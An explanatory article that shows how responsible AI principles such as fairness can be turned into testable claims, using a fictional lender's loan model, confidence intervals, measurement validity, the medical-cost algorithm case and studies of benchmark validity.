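# From responsible AI principles to testable evidence: fairness across groups, changing data, unusual scenarios and explanations

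## Responsible AI principles and the evidence they call for

Responsible AI principles are statements of the values that an organisation says its AI systems will respect. Companies, governments, professional associations and international bodies have published many of them since about 2016, and they often include fairness, robustness and explainability. Fairness usually means that a system does not unjustifiably disadvantage people because of their sex, ethnicity or a similar attribute. Robustness means that it keeps working when conditions change or an input is unusual. Explainability means that a person can get an understandable reason for an output.

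Responsible AI principles state aims, and finding out whether a system meets them requires observing that system. Consider a fictional lender that screens loan applications with an AI model and says on its website, "Our AI treats every applicant fairly." The board may well mean this, but the statement could stay the same whether the model rejected 2% or 40% of the applicants who would have repaid, and even if most of those wrongly rejected were women. A policy statement is not evidence about a system because it records only an intention, which is compatible with any error rate.

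### Where the principles came from

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) gathered 84 documents with ethical guidelines for AI, 88% of them published after 2016. Private companies wrote 19 and government agencies 18. Thirty-four came from the United States and the United Kingdom, and no African or South American country had produced one on its own.

Governments also began to agree on common texts. In 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mainly high-income countries, adopted its AI Principles. *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), calls them the first intergovernmental standard on AI. In the same year, an expert group of the European Commission proposed four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. In 2023 the US National Institute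 of Standards and Technology (NIST) added its AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary but goes further than a list of values. *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, describes the framework as a kind of soft law that gives companies a shared vocabulary for risk and encourages documentation and continuous testing.

Transparency and fairness appear in most of these texts. Jobin and colleagues found transparency, under which they include explainability, in 73 of their 84 documents, and justice and fairness in 68. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), which compares 21 prominent guidelines, reports fairness, non-discrimination or justice in 17. Robustness is harder to count because the tally of the 84 documents doesn't list it separately. The nearest entries, safety and security, fall under "non-maleficence" (60 documents). Later lists do include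 robustness. *A Framework for Ethical AI at the United Nations* (2021) has "technical robustness and safety" as a principle, and Stanford HAI cites the European guidelines, the OECD principles and the NIST framework as references for all three properties.

The same principles recur for practical reasons. Most current AI systems learn their behaviour from data rather than following rules written by a programmer. A system that learns from past decisions can reproduce a past disadvantage, which makes fairness a concern. Robustness is a concern because a system that fits one body of data may fail on another. People can seldom read the calculations inside these systems, so it is natural to demand explanations. Mittelstadt (2019), an ethicist at Oxford, notes in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that often no single person fully understands a system's design or can predict its behaviour.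 The lists of principles also draw on medical ethics, whose four classic principles they closely resemble, as Mittelstadt points out.

However, no principle appeared in all 84 documents, and Jobin and colleagues found that the issuers differed on what the principles meant, why they mattered, whom they bound and how to carry them out. Fairness could mean the absence of bias in a dataset, a right to appeal, or fair access to the benefits of AI. Some issuers wanted technical standards, others wanted a more diverse workforce, and data protection offices in particular wanted testing and audits.

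### What a principle can settle

An observation is evidence for a claim if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. The lender's web page is therefore very weak evidence that its model is unbiased, because a lender with a biased model could publish the same page. Firms that publish principles may also take more care with their models, but that would need separate data to establish.

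Mittelstadt adds a reason why principles give so little direction even to people who want to follow them. "Fairness" and "dignity" are what philosophers call essentially contested concepts: reasonable people hold conflicting views of what they require, and a short statement lets everyone sign without finding this out. The conflict comes into the open only when somebody has to specify a requirement and test it. Medicine faces the same difficulty but has institutions for dealing with it, among them ethics committees, licensing, detailed codes of conduct and sanctions for negligence. AI development, Mittelstadt argued, lacked four things that medicine has:

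- a common aim, with a duty to put the client's interests first;
- a long professional history with settled norms;
- proven methods for turning principles into practice;
- strong legal and professional accountability.

The fourth point is somewhat dated, since the European Union now has binding law on AI. The third has held up better. Morley, Kinsey and colleagues (2021), in *Operationalising AI ethics*, observed that guidelines were plentiful but very few systems existed for checking compliance. In their survey of practitioners, 91% called ethical design very important, but only 13% had used ethical design specifications, which state what a product must do. The researchers recruited the 54 respondents through social media and mailing lists, so the results are illustrative and shouldn't be read as estimates for the industry.

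Principles are still useful because they help an organisation know what to look for. Without a commitment to fairness, nobody at a lender has an obvious reason to compare loan refusals for men and women, so the comparison may never happen. Principles can also assign duties by naming who must answer for a system and who may stop its release. Their vagueness is useful too, because it lets organisations define fairness differently for loans and medical diagnosis.

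Companies tend to override principles that they don't measure. Stanford HAI's *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (2023) draws on interviews with 25 AI ethics practitioners, who described working without institutional support in firms that set their goals in metrics. Ethics was hard to quantify, so it was easy to postpone when a launch was near. This is an organisational reason to turn principles into measurable claims, in addition to the logical one.

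### Policies on paper and results in public

Responsible AI policies have become common. In a survey of business leaders by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey, the share of organisations without one fell from 24% in 2024 to 11% in 2025. The survey excludes China and relies on what leaders report about their own firms. As policies spread, the share of organisations actively working to reduce risks to equity and fairness fell from 29% to 22%, and the share doing so for explainability fell from 26% to 23%. A general loss of interest cannot explain these declines, because the share working on inaccuracy rose from 55% to 71%.

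A survey by the American Arbitration Association comes closest to asking companies about evidence. The association is a not-for-profit provider of dispute resolution that also helps organisations with AI governance, so it has some interest in finding that they need help. According to its announcement of the results, *Most Organizations Have AI Governance; Few Say It Works in Practice* (2026), the research firm iResearch questioned 500 senior legal and executive leaders at large US and Canadian organisations, 70% of which had revenue of at least $1 billion. *The AI Governance Gap*, a longer account of the survey, reports that 87% had formal AI governance principles or policies. Only 22% were very confident that they could produce sufficient evidence of their governance decisions for a regulator, auditor or court, and another 72% were somewhat confident.

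The question behind the 22% figure concerned evidence of decisions, such as who approved a system and when. A company could have a complete record of approvals without having measured a single error rate. The figure also does not describe small firms or other countries. Experience seems to matter a good deal, since 61% of organisations that use AI extensively were very confident.

Companies' public disclosures provide even less evidence. The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO reviewed the disclosures of 2,972 companies worldwide and found that 43.7% reported an AI strategy or guidelines, 13% named a governance framework and 9% stated controls against bias. Of the companies with such controls, 2%, or about five companies, cited a third-party audit. A firm may test its systems without saying so, so these figures measure disclosure rather than practice. Still, they contrast sharply with the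 language of the policies. *New data reveals AI governance gap between policy and practice* (Fowler, 2026) reports on an earlier sample of 1,000 companies from the same project. In that sample, 48% had a strategy, and 71% of those strategies included principles with words such as ethical, safe or trustworthy, which means about a third of all the companies had such principles.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models publish test results with every release, and nearly all of them report scores on the same capability benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions in subjects such as mathematics and coding. They report far less on responsible AI. Stanford HAI looked for results on nine responsible AI benchmarks across seven prominent models of 2025 and found none for most combinations of model and benchmark. Only one model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had results on more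 than two. Stanford HAI acknowledges that developers run internal tests, but they rarely publish the results in a form that outsiders can compare. For fairness, privacy and explainability, the standardised data needed to follow progress over time do not exist. This is partly because standardisation is difficult, since a fairness measure that suits a hiring tool may make no sense for a diagnostic one.

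In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) scored 186 release reports from developers, and 248 later sources mostly from third parties, on how much detail they gave about seven topics, including bias and unequal performance. A source scored 0 for not mentioning a topic, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result, and 3 for a result with enough detail to interpret it. Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64. Part of the gap probably comes from the method, because developers scored 0 on topics they ignored, whereas third-party studies entered the sample because they had evaluated something.

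This objection does not apply to comparisons of the developers' own records over time, which the researchers found showed a decline in reporting on bias. Meta, for example, reported in detail on bias for its first two Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release in the sample. The decline was not steady, as the average bias score rose from 0.32 for the 22 models from the second quarter of 2025 to 1.09 for the 11 models from the third. One developer told the researchers that bias was "not a priority right now" and mentioned the political climate.

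### The basic measurements

The lender needs a few statistical terms to replace its sentence about fairness with a result. Its *model* is a program that takes in loan applications, with details such as income and existing debts, and flags the applicants it predicts will default. The lender refuses those applicants. To check the model's predictions, the lender sets aside a *test set* of 1,000 past loans that were not used to build the model. Each loan's *label* is its recorded outcome, repaid or defaulted. Statisticians call the outcome a model is built to detect "positive", even when it is unwelcome, so here a positive is a default.

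| | Repaid (negative) | Defaulted (positive) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged by the model | 80 | 140 | 220 |
| Not flagged | 720 | 60 | 780 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The model is right about 860 of the 1,000 loans (720 + 140), an accuracy of 86%, but a model that flagged nobody would reach 80%. Accuracy also combines two kinds of error that harm different people. The *false positive rate* is the share of actual negatives that the model marks positive, which here is 80 of the 800 borrowers who repaid, or 10%. In use, such borrowers would be denied loans they would have paid back. The *false negative rate* is the share of actual positives that the model marks negative, which here is 60 of the 200 borrowers who defaulted, or 30%. The lender bears the loss from these errors.

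Another 1,000 loans would have given slightly different rates. A 95% *confidence interval* expresses this uncertainty as a range, with a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 repeated samples. For a rate p measured on n cases, the usual approximation is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

For the false positive rate, p is 0.10 and n is 800, which gives 10% ± 2.1 points, or 7.9% to 12.1%. For the false negative rate, the range is 23.6% to 36.4%. It is wider mainly because only 200 people defaulted.

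The interval accounts only for chance in which applicants ended up in the test set. It assumes that future applicants come from the same *data distribution* as the test set, meaning the same mix of cases (incomes, debts, types of job) and the same relation between those details and default. If the lender starts advertising to students, or a recession begins, the assumption fails and the true rate may lie well outside the interval. The assumption may be false from the start, because the lender has labels only for people it lent to and doesn't know which of the refused applicants would have repaid.

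So even a careful table of errors leaves four questions open, and each needs its own kind of test:

1. Are the error rates similar for different groups of people? Suppose that 600 of the borrowers who repaid were men and 200 were women. The 80 false positives could be 60 men and 20 women, which is 10% of each group, or 30 men and 50 women, which is 5% and 25%.
2. Do the error rates hold when the data change?
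3. What does the model do in unusual scenarios, which 1,000 ordinary loans may not include at all?
4. When the lender gives an applicant a reason for a refusal, is that what actually produced the model's output?

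## Turning a principle into a claim that a test can refute

In December 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against IntelliVision Technologies, which sells facial recognition software for home security systems. IntelliVision had advertised software with "zero gender or racial bias". The FTC alleged that the company had no evidence for this, and that it had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people, plus computer-made variants of those images, rather than on "millions" of faces as it claimed. IntelliVision settled, so no court has ruled on the allegations. The FTC's order, made final in 2025, forbids the company to advertise its facial recognition as accurate or unbiased unless it relies on "competent and reliable testing". Each violation can cost up to $51,744.

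The FTC's summary of the order does not specify what a test of bias would have to measure. In a separate opinion, *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) supported the bias charge but declined to define "bias". Ferguson wrote that unequal error rates are one possible definition and that the matter is open to philosophical and political dispute. Other definitions might depend on the developers' intentions, the care they took during training, or whether a statistical difference reflects a real difference in the world. In Ferguson's view, because IntelliVision had used the word without choosing a definition, it had to substantiate every reasonable interpretation that a consumer might give the claim. One such interpretation is that false positive and false negative rates are equal across sex and race, which was not true of IntelliVision's software.

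Ferguson was writing about advertising law and speaking for only one commissioner, but his reasoning gives any company a practical reason to define its terms. A company that advertises an undefined word must be ready to prove several different things, and some definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once. Stating a definition leaves it with one thing to prove. By this reasoning, the lender's sentence, "Our AI treats every applicant fairly", is more of a liability than a precise statement would be. The lender could instead make a *testable claim*, which is a statement about a named system that specifies the population, the measure, the limit and the conditions, so that a result could show it to be false.

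### Four levels between an idea and a number

Social scientists have measured things that nobody can observe directly, such as ideology and democracy, for more than fifty years. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapted one of their frameworks to AI. It has four levels:

1. The *background concept* is everything that people mean by a word such as "fair".
2. The *systematised concept* is one explicit definition, which ties the word to something observable.
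3. The *measurement instrument* is the set of procedures and materials that produce numbers, such as test cases, instructions for human raters and scoring rules.
4. The *measurement* is the number itself.

Their main example is a company that wants to know how much text its chatbot produces that demeans social groups. The background concept covers every group and every sense of "demeaning". To systematise it, the company first picks some groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. It then draws on linguistics and social psychology to identify patterns that mark demeaning text, such as equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease. The systematised concept is the number of these patterns in an output. For its instrument, the company might write guidelines with examples and counterexamples, train people to count the patterns, and add up their counts. It must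 also decide which outputs to examine before it can get a measurement. A count from customer service conversations in English may be no guide to how the chatbot behaves elsewhere.

Separating the levels helps people find out what they disagree about. In this example, people with disabilities might object that the list of patterns leaves out calling them "inspirational". That is a criticism of the definition, and making it requires no technical knowledge. An auditor might accept the definition but find a software bug that leaves one pattern out of the total, which is a fault in the instrument that a programmer can fix.

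Wallach and colleagues argue that AI developers often jump from the first level to the third. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping in language models, came with only a general definition of a stereotype, so crowdworkers had to rely on their own understanding of the word. Some might count a true generalisation about a group as a stereotype and others might not, which makes it hard to know what a score on either benchmark represents.

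### Reliability and validity

Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, use the social science term *construct* for an abstract property that a test is meant to measure, such as fairness, creditworthiness or teacher effectiveness. They recommend checking any measure of a construct for reliability and validity.

A measure is reliable if it gives similar results for similar inputs, including when somebody repeats the measurement later and the construct has not changed. Many US school districts score teachers by the change in their pupils' test results. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years of experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. A teacher's effectiveness is very unlikely to change that much in a year, so the swing suggests that the score depended heavily on something else.

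*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the construct it names. Reliability doesn't guarantee it, since a bathroom scale can show the same figure every morning and still be useless for measuring height. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of weaknesses in the evaluation of language models, notes that benchmarks can likewise yield a stable score while covering too little of their construct. Jacobs and Wallach describe seven kinds of evidence that bear on validity. Five are easy to illustrate with the lender if we suppose that it measures fairness by how often it refuses people who would have repaid.

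| Kind of validity | What to check | Example for the lender |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Content | Whether the measure covers the construct and nothing else | Applicants may also think it unfair to be offered a smaller loan or a higher interest rate |
| Convergent | Whether the measure agrees with sound measures of the same construct | Experienced staff who review a sample of refusals by hand should find a similar pattern |
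| Discriminant | Whether the measure stays distinct from measures of other constructs | The figure should not simply follow the overall default rate up and down |
| Predictive | Whether the measure predicts related facts outside the test | Groups with more wrongful refusals should win more appeals |
| Consequential | What happens once people use the measure | Staff may discourage some people from applying, to improve the figure |

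The other two kinds are face validity, meaning the measure looks plausible, and hypothesis validity, meaning its results support what researchers already know about the construct.

### Medical costs and medical need

A measure with poor validity can do harm even when it is precise and the people who chose it had good reasons. The best-documented case is in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). US health systems run programmes that give extra help, such as dedicated nurses, to patients with complex needs. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. The researchers obtained the inputs, scores and outcomes of one widely used algorithm for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital. Patients who scored above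 the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically.

The construct here was how much a patient would benefit from extra help. Health systems assumed that patients with the greatest needs would benefit most, which is loosely a systematised concept. The algorithm's developer measured need by the next year's medical costs. This seemed reasonable because insurance records contain exact costs and sicker people usually cost more to treat.

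Black and White patients who received the same score from the algorithm went on to have similar costs. At the median score, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. This happened because the health system spent an average of $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers suggest several causes, including transport, work and childcare that make it harder to see a doctor, lower trust in the health system, and doctors treating Black patients differently. Predicting costs accurately therefore made the algorithm biased as a measure of need, even though it did not take race as an input.

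The researchers estimated the effect in two ways, with quite different results. In the first, they simulated a selection with no gap in health by replacing White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation shows how large the gap was, but no model could select patients this way in practice, because the method relies on illnesses recorded during the year the algorithm was meant to predict.

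In the second, they trained new models that differed only in the outcome they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total costs, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. This comparison is the better guide to what a closer measure can achieve by itself. However, the model that predicted chronic conditions was worse at identifying high-cost patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the model that predicted costs.

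The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the finding. By one measure, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer changed the target to a combination of health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

Researchers disagree about what kind of failure this was. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity check, because it is a reliable and well-measured indicator of how much care people use. On this view, cost was an *ethically* inadequate substitute for need. That seems right if the person doing the check takes the construct to be use of care. But the programme was for people in need, and Jacobs and Wallach count the case as a failure of validity in several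 respects. Obermeyer and colleagues exposed the problem with a check of predictive validity, comparing the scores with patients' actual health. Such a check can work only if somebody has first written down what the number is supposed to represent.

### The lender's claim

The fictional lender offers personal loans of up to $15,000 and takes applications online and in its branches. People there mean different things by "fair". Some have in mind equal refusal rates for men and women, others equal treatment of applicants with the same finances, and others a proper appeal. After consulting applicants, staff and lawyers, the lender settles on one definition to test first: among people who would repay, women and men should be equally likely to be refused. It can observe this, at least roughly, by comparing the false positive rates for women and men. The resulting claim is longer than the sentence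 on its website:

> Among adults who apply online for a personal loan of up to $15,000 and would repay it, version 3.2 of our screening model flags women and men at rates that differ by no more than 3 percentage points. We are 95% confident of this, as long as the application form and refusal threshold stay the same and the mix of applicants resembles that of 2024.

Each part closes off a way in which the lender could keep saying "fair" whatever happened.

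| Part of the claim | The lender's choice | What could happen without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System version | Version 3.2, with its current refusal threshold | The lender updates the model and goes on quoting the old result |
| Population | Adults applying online for up to $15,000 | Readers assume that the result covers branch customers, whom nobody tested |
| Measure | Women's false positive rate minus men's | Staff switch to whichever measure looks best |
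| Limit | 3 percentage points in either direction | Any difference can pass as small |
| Confidence level | 95% | A lucky sample settles the matter |
| Conditions | Same form and threshold, and applicants like those of 2024 | The claim outlives the circumstances in which it was true |

The lender defines the measure in more detail in a test plan. It counts a loan as defaulted if the borrower falls 90 days behind within a year. It tests the model on loans from 2024, before it began using the model, because it knows how those loans turned out even where the model would have refused the applicant. It still doesn't know whether the applicants its staff turned down in 2024 would have defaulted, so the test covers a somewhat narrower population than the claim. An honest report would mention this limitation.

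The plan also needs a rule for reading the result. The lender calculates a 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two rates. If the whole interval lies between −3 and +3 points, the result supports the claim. If the whole interval lies outside that range, the result refutes it. If the interval covers values both inside and outside the range, the test has not settled the question. Three possible results show how the rule works:

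| Borrowers who repaid | False positive rate, men | False positive rate, women | Difference, with 95% interval | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 600 men, 200 women | 5% | 25% | 20 points (13.7 to 26.3) | Refuted |
| 600 men, 200 women | 10% | 10% | 0 points (−4.8 to 4.8) | Undecided |
| 6,000 men, 2,000 women | 10% | 10% | 0 points (−1.5 to 1.5) | Supported |

In the second row, the lender found no difference but still cannot make its claim, because a true difference of 4 points could easily have produced the same data. A company that reports "we found no significant difference" after a small test may be in the same position. The rule puts the burden of proof on the lender, which matches the FTC's approach to IntelliVision.

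### Choosing the limit

The lender's *tolerance band* is the range of differences that it declares acceptable before testing. The lender cannot derive the 3-point limit from statistics alone, because the choice is partly a judgement about harm. Suppose that 15,000 women who would repay apply each year. If the model flags them at a rate 3 points above men's, it wrongly refuses 450 more women a year than it would at the men's rate. People who find 450 too many can use this figure to argue for a narrower band.

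The lender can also choose a limit by comparing the model with the alternatives. If, before it adopted the model, its loan officers' rate of wrongful refusals was 5 percentage points higher for women than for men, a limit of 6 points would let the model widen that gap. The law may set its own limit. The lender also has to consider how much data it has, because with a limit of half a point, most tests on a few thousand loans would be inconclusive.

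No test could support a limit of zero, even though it may look like the most principled choice. Every confidence interval from a finite sample has some width, so the data are always compatible with a small difference. Evidence could therefore refute IntelliVision's claim of "zero gender or racial bias", read as equal error rates, but could never establish it.

The lender should fix the band before anyone sees the results, because people find it easy to justify a limit that their system has just met. If a team measures a difference of 4 points a week before launch, somebody will probably argue that 5 points is a sensible limit. People can also choose the measure, population or test set to suit the results. Suppose that a model's true difference lies outside the band and that each test has a 5% chance of passing it by luck. A team that runs ten independent tests and reports the best one has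 a chance of 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of reporting a pass. Tests that share data are not independent, so the chance would usually be lower than 40%, but still above 5%.

Laws that require testing don't necessarily remove this freedom. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, point out that if a rule demands an evaluation without specifying what counts as valid evidence, developers keep substantial discretion over test questions, scoring, thresholds and reporting. They recommend that developers specify their procedures in advance and report how much the results depend on them. The lender could specify its procedures in a simple dated document that contains the claim, the test plan and the reasons for the 3 points. If it later learns that the limit was a mistake, it can change the limit for the next test and still report the first result against the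 original limit.

### What benchmark scores measure

The lender designed a test for its own model, while developers of general-purpose language models mostly rely on published benchmarks. A benchmark's name, such as "bias", "safety" or "reasoning", is not evidence that its questions measure that property.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed the construct validity of language model benchmarks. They searched 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, published up to 2024, and 29 experts examined the 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark. Of these articles, 78.2% defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were of contested concepts such as harmlessness. Only 53.4% of the articles gave any evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Fewer than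 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

The sources of the questions were also a problem. Readily available datasets were the only source for 12.3% of the benchmarks and one of several sources for another 27.0%. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from a mathematics exam that pupils sit without calculators. The examiners choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score would not predict how well a language model performs with larger numbers, on which such models do worse.

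These percentages depend on the reviewers' judgement. Two experts read each of 46 articles, and their agreement averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. This is only moderate agreement, so the exact figures are less reliable than the general pattern. The review also relies on what the creators wrote about their benchmarks, and a benchmark may be better or worse than its documentation suggests.

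In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks and ranked the models on each. Benchmarks that measure the same construct should rank the models similarly (convergent validity), and should agree more than benchmarks that measure different constructs (discriminant validity). The researchers dropped four benchmarks because the models' scores were too similar and four because the answer format distorted the scores, then analysed the other 48.

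The rankings from benchmarks with the same safety label, such as bias or refusal of harmful requests, often disagreed. Among capability benchmarks, those for reasoning agreed with those for knowledge about as well as with one another, so the two labels may not refer to separate abilities.

The most important result for fairness concerns BBQ, a benchmark that developers use to test for social bias. In one item, a passage says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must choose who is strong. The passage doesn't say, so the correct choice is "not answerable". A model that picks John may have absorbed a stereotype, or it may just be bad at recognizing that information is missing. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy had a higher average correlation with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). BBQ accuracy is often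 the only bias result that developers publish with a new commercial model. If it rises from one version to the next, the developer may have improved the model's reasoning without reducing its bias.

There are reasons to be careful with this finding. General ability could account for part of the link with reasoning, because strong models tend to do well on most tests and the analysis did not remove this effect. Bias may also be several different things, in which case bias benchmarks would agree poorly even if each were sound. The comparison does not apply to BBQ's separate bias score. On the other hand, the study's findings held for models released before October 2024 and for later ones, and not every benchmark did poorly. OR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests, fitted its own label far better than any alternative the researchers tried.

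Desai and colleagues also found that a test's design can influence its results more than the subject it is meant to measure. Results for gender bias on one benchmark correlated more closely with results for racial bias on the same benchmark than with results for gender bias on another. In a set of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted agreement between results better than a shared construct did.

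Khan and Hadfield-Menell looked more closely at the scoring in five benchmarks that test whether a language model will help with harmful requests. All five take their categories from AI providers' usage policies. Each consists of a set of prompts and a *scorer*, another language model instructed to judge the answers. The researchers tested 13 openly available models on all 25 combinations of prompt set and scorer. Every scorer judged the same answers, so any difference between scorers came from the scoring alone.

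Those differences could be large. The ForbiddenQuestions benchmark's own scorer marked 97% of the answers to its prompts as unsafe, because it counted almost anything that looked like an answer. The JailbreakBench scorer, which requires specific harmful details, marked about 12% of the same answers as unsafe. Across the experiment, the rate of unsafe answers varied more when the researchers swapped scorers (a median standard deviation of 0.155) than when they swapped prompts (0.099). But this held for only 8 of the 13 models, and the researchers call the comparison "suggestive rather than conclusive".

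The choice of prompts and scorer also affected which models looked safer. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their places, but the middle of the ranking was unstable, and one model fine-tuned for finance moved across nine of the 13 positions. Benchmarks ranked the models similarly for fraud, with an average correlation of 0.84, but much less so for privacy, at 0.29. One benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model "protects privacy", at least for models like these.

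The lender also has a scorer, a rule that counts a borrower as having defaulted if they fall 90 days behind within a year. If staff grant payment holidays more readily to some customers than to others, the rule partly measures staff leniency, much as medical costs partly measured access to care. The lender can check how much this matters by repeating the test with a different rule, such as 30 days behind or any missed payment that led to a payment holiday. If the result changes, the claim has to state which rule it uses, and the lender needs a reason for choosing that rule.

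### Whether measurement narrows the question

Some ethicists think this approach is mistaken from the start. Herzog and Blank (2024), in *A systemic perspective on bridging the principles-to-practice gap*, criticise the demand for clear, actionable ethical rules, especially when companies want them to speed up adoption or create trust. They argue that such rules tend to reduce ethics to another part of technical implementation. They object equally to leaving ethics to hired experts. According to Hankins, who reviewed the article for the Bassetti Foundation, they see these attitudes as "ethics as a service". They would prefer developers to work through the ethical questions themselves, as part of their profession and together with people who know the subject from experience.

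Once the lender has a testable claim, its staff may debate whether the limit should be 3 points or 4 and never ask whether the lender should base decisions on people's shopping habits, or whether its interest rates are exploitative. Wang and Blok (2025), in *Why putting artificial intelligence ethics into practice is not enough*, add that attention to individual systems can crowd out structural problems. For example, women may be refused more often because they earn less, and a test of error rates among people who would repay does not address that. Jacobs (2021), in *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI*, warns that calling a system "fair" when it meets a narrow definition can deepen an inequality, because the unequal outcomes are then labelled "fair" too.

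Jacobs nevertheless favours explicit measurement, and the reason is the best answer to Herzog and Blank. Every system that sorts people already contains a measure of something, even if nobody has written it down. Choosing that measure is a decision about how to treat people, and it usually stays hidden in the technical work. Nobody asked patients whether cost was a good measure of their need, and they could not tell from the score that there was anything to question. Jacobs and Wallach similarly argue that many disputes over mathematical definitions of fairness are really about values and should be argued openly as such. A written definition lets people without technical training take part. An applicant who reads the lender's claim can object that it ignores interest rates, that it covers sex but omits ethnicity, or that 450 women a year is too many.

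This answers the charge that measurement hides ethical choices, but only if the lender publishes the claim so that applicants can dispute it, and takes objections seriously. It is a weaker answer to Wang and Blok, since no claim about one company's model can settle whether women's lower pay is just. The lender could reduce this problem by removing the word "fair" from its website and describing the published figures as a difference in wrongful refusals between women and men.

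## Comparing errors across groups of people

The lender's claim compares women and men only on their false positive rates. A critic could use several other measures and call each one a test of fairness. A model that passes one of these tests usually fails another, often because of arithmetic rather than bad design.

Suppose the lender compares two groups, A and B, with 1,000 applicants each. In group A, 800 applicants would repay, and in group B, 600 would. These shares, 80% and 60%, are the groups' *base rates* of repayment. In both groups, the model approves 90% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would not. Suppose also, for now, that the lender knows whether each applicant, including those it refuses, would repay.

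| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would repay, approved | 720 | 540 |
| Would repay, flagged | 80 | 60 |
| Would default, approved | 40 | 80 |
| Would default, flagged | 160 | 320 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

### The main measures and the harms they track

In the formulas below, G is a person's group, Y = 1 means the person defaults, and Ŷ = 1 means the model flags the person, so Ŷ = 0 is an approval. P(Ŷ = 0 | G = A) is the share of people in group A who are approved.

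The *selection rate* is the share of a group that the model approves:

P(Ŷ = 0 | G = g)

The selection rate is 76% in group A and 62% in group B, a ratio of 0.82. *Demographic parity* requires equal selection rates, or a ratio of 1. The selection rate shows how much of a group goes without loans, for whatever reason. It does not account for who would repay, so a lender could achieve parity by choosing carefully in group A and at random in group B.

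*Equalised odds* requires the groups to have the same false positive rate and the same true positive rate, which is the share of defaulters that the model flags:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = g) and P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = g)

The model meets this requirement, with rates of 10% and 80% in both groups. If one group had a higher false positive rate, more of its creditworthy members would be refused loans. If one group had a lower true positive rate, more of its likely defaulters would get loans, which costs the lender money and can leave the borrowers in debt.

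*Predictive value* is the share of decisions of one kind that turn out to be right. For approvals it is

P(Y = 0 | Ŷ = 0, G = g)

which is 94.7% in group A (720 of 760) and 87.1% in group B (540 of 620). Approved borrowers in group B therefore default more than twice as often. For flags, P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = g), the order reverses, with 66.7% in group A and 84.2% in group B. A third of the refusals in group A are mistakes, so a refused applicant there has better grounds for an appeal. Unequal predictive value means that the same decision is less reliable for one group.

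*Calibration within groups* applies to models that produce a score S, here the estimated probability of default. It requires that for every score s,

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s

Among applicants with a score of 20%, for example, 20% should default in each group. If 30% of those in group B defaulted, the score would understate their risk, and a loan officer who knew this would have a reason to treat them more harshly than other applicants with the same score.

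Many papers count approval as the positive outcome, which swaps the names of several of these rates. It is safer to describe the people concerned, as in "creditworthy applicants refused".

### Why the measures conflict

Let p be the share of a group that would repay, a the approval rate among those people, and b the approval rate among people who would default. The selection rate is then

ap + b(1 − p) = b + (a − b)p

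If a and b are the same in both groups but p differs, the selection rates must also differ unless a equals b. When a equals b, the model is useless because it approves defaulters at the same rate as everyone else.

For predictive value, it is easier to work with odds. Among approved applicants, the ratio of people who repay to people who default is

(a/b) × p/(1 − p)

The model's error rates set the multiplier a/b at 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. Group A starts with 4 repayers for each defaulter and ends with 18, so 94.7% are repayers. Group B starts with 1.5 and ends with 6.75, so 87.1% are repayers. The odds stay unequal because they started unequal and the model multiplies both groups' odds by the same number. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published an equivalent relation in 2017, in work on risk scores for criminal defendants.

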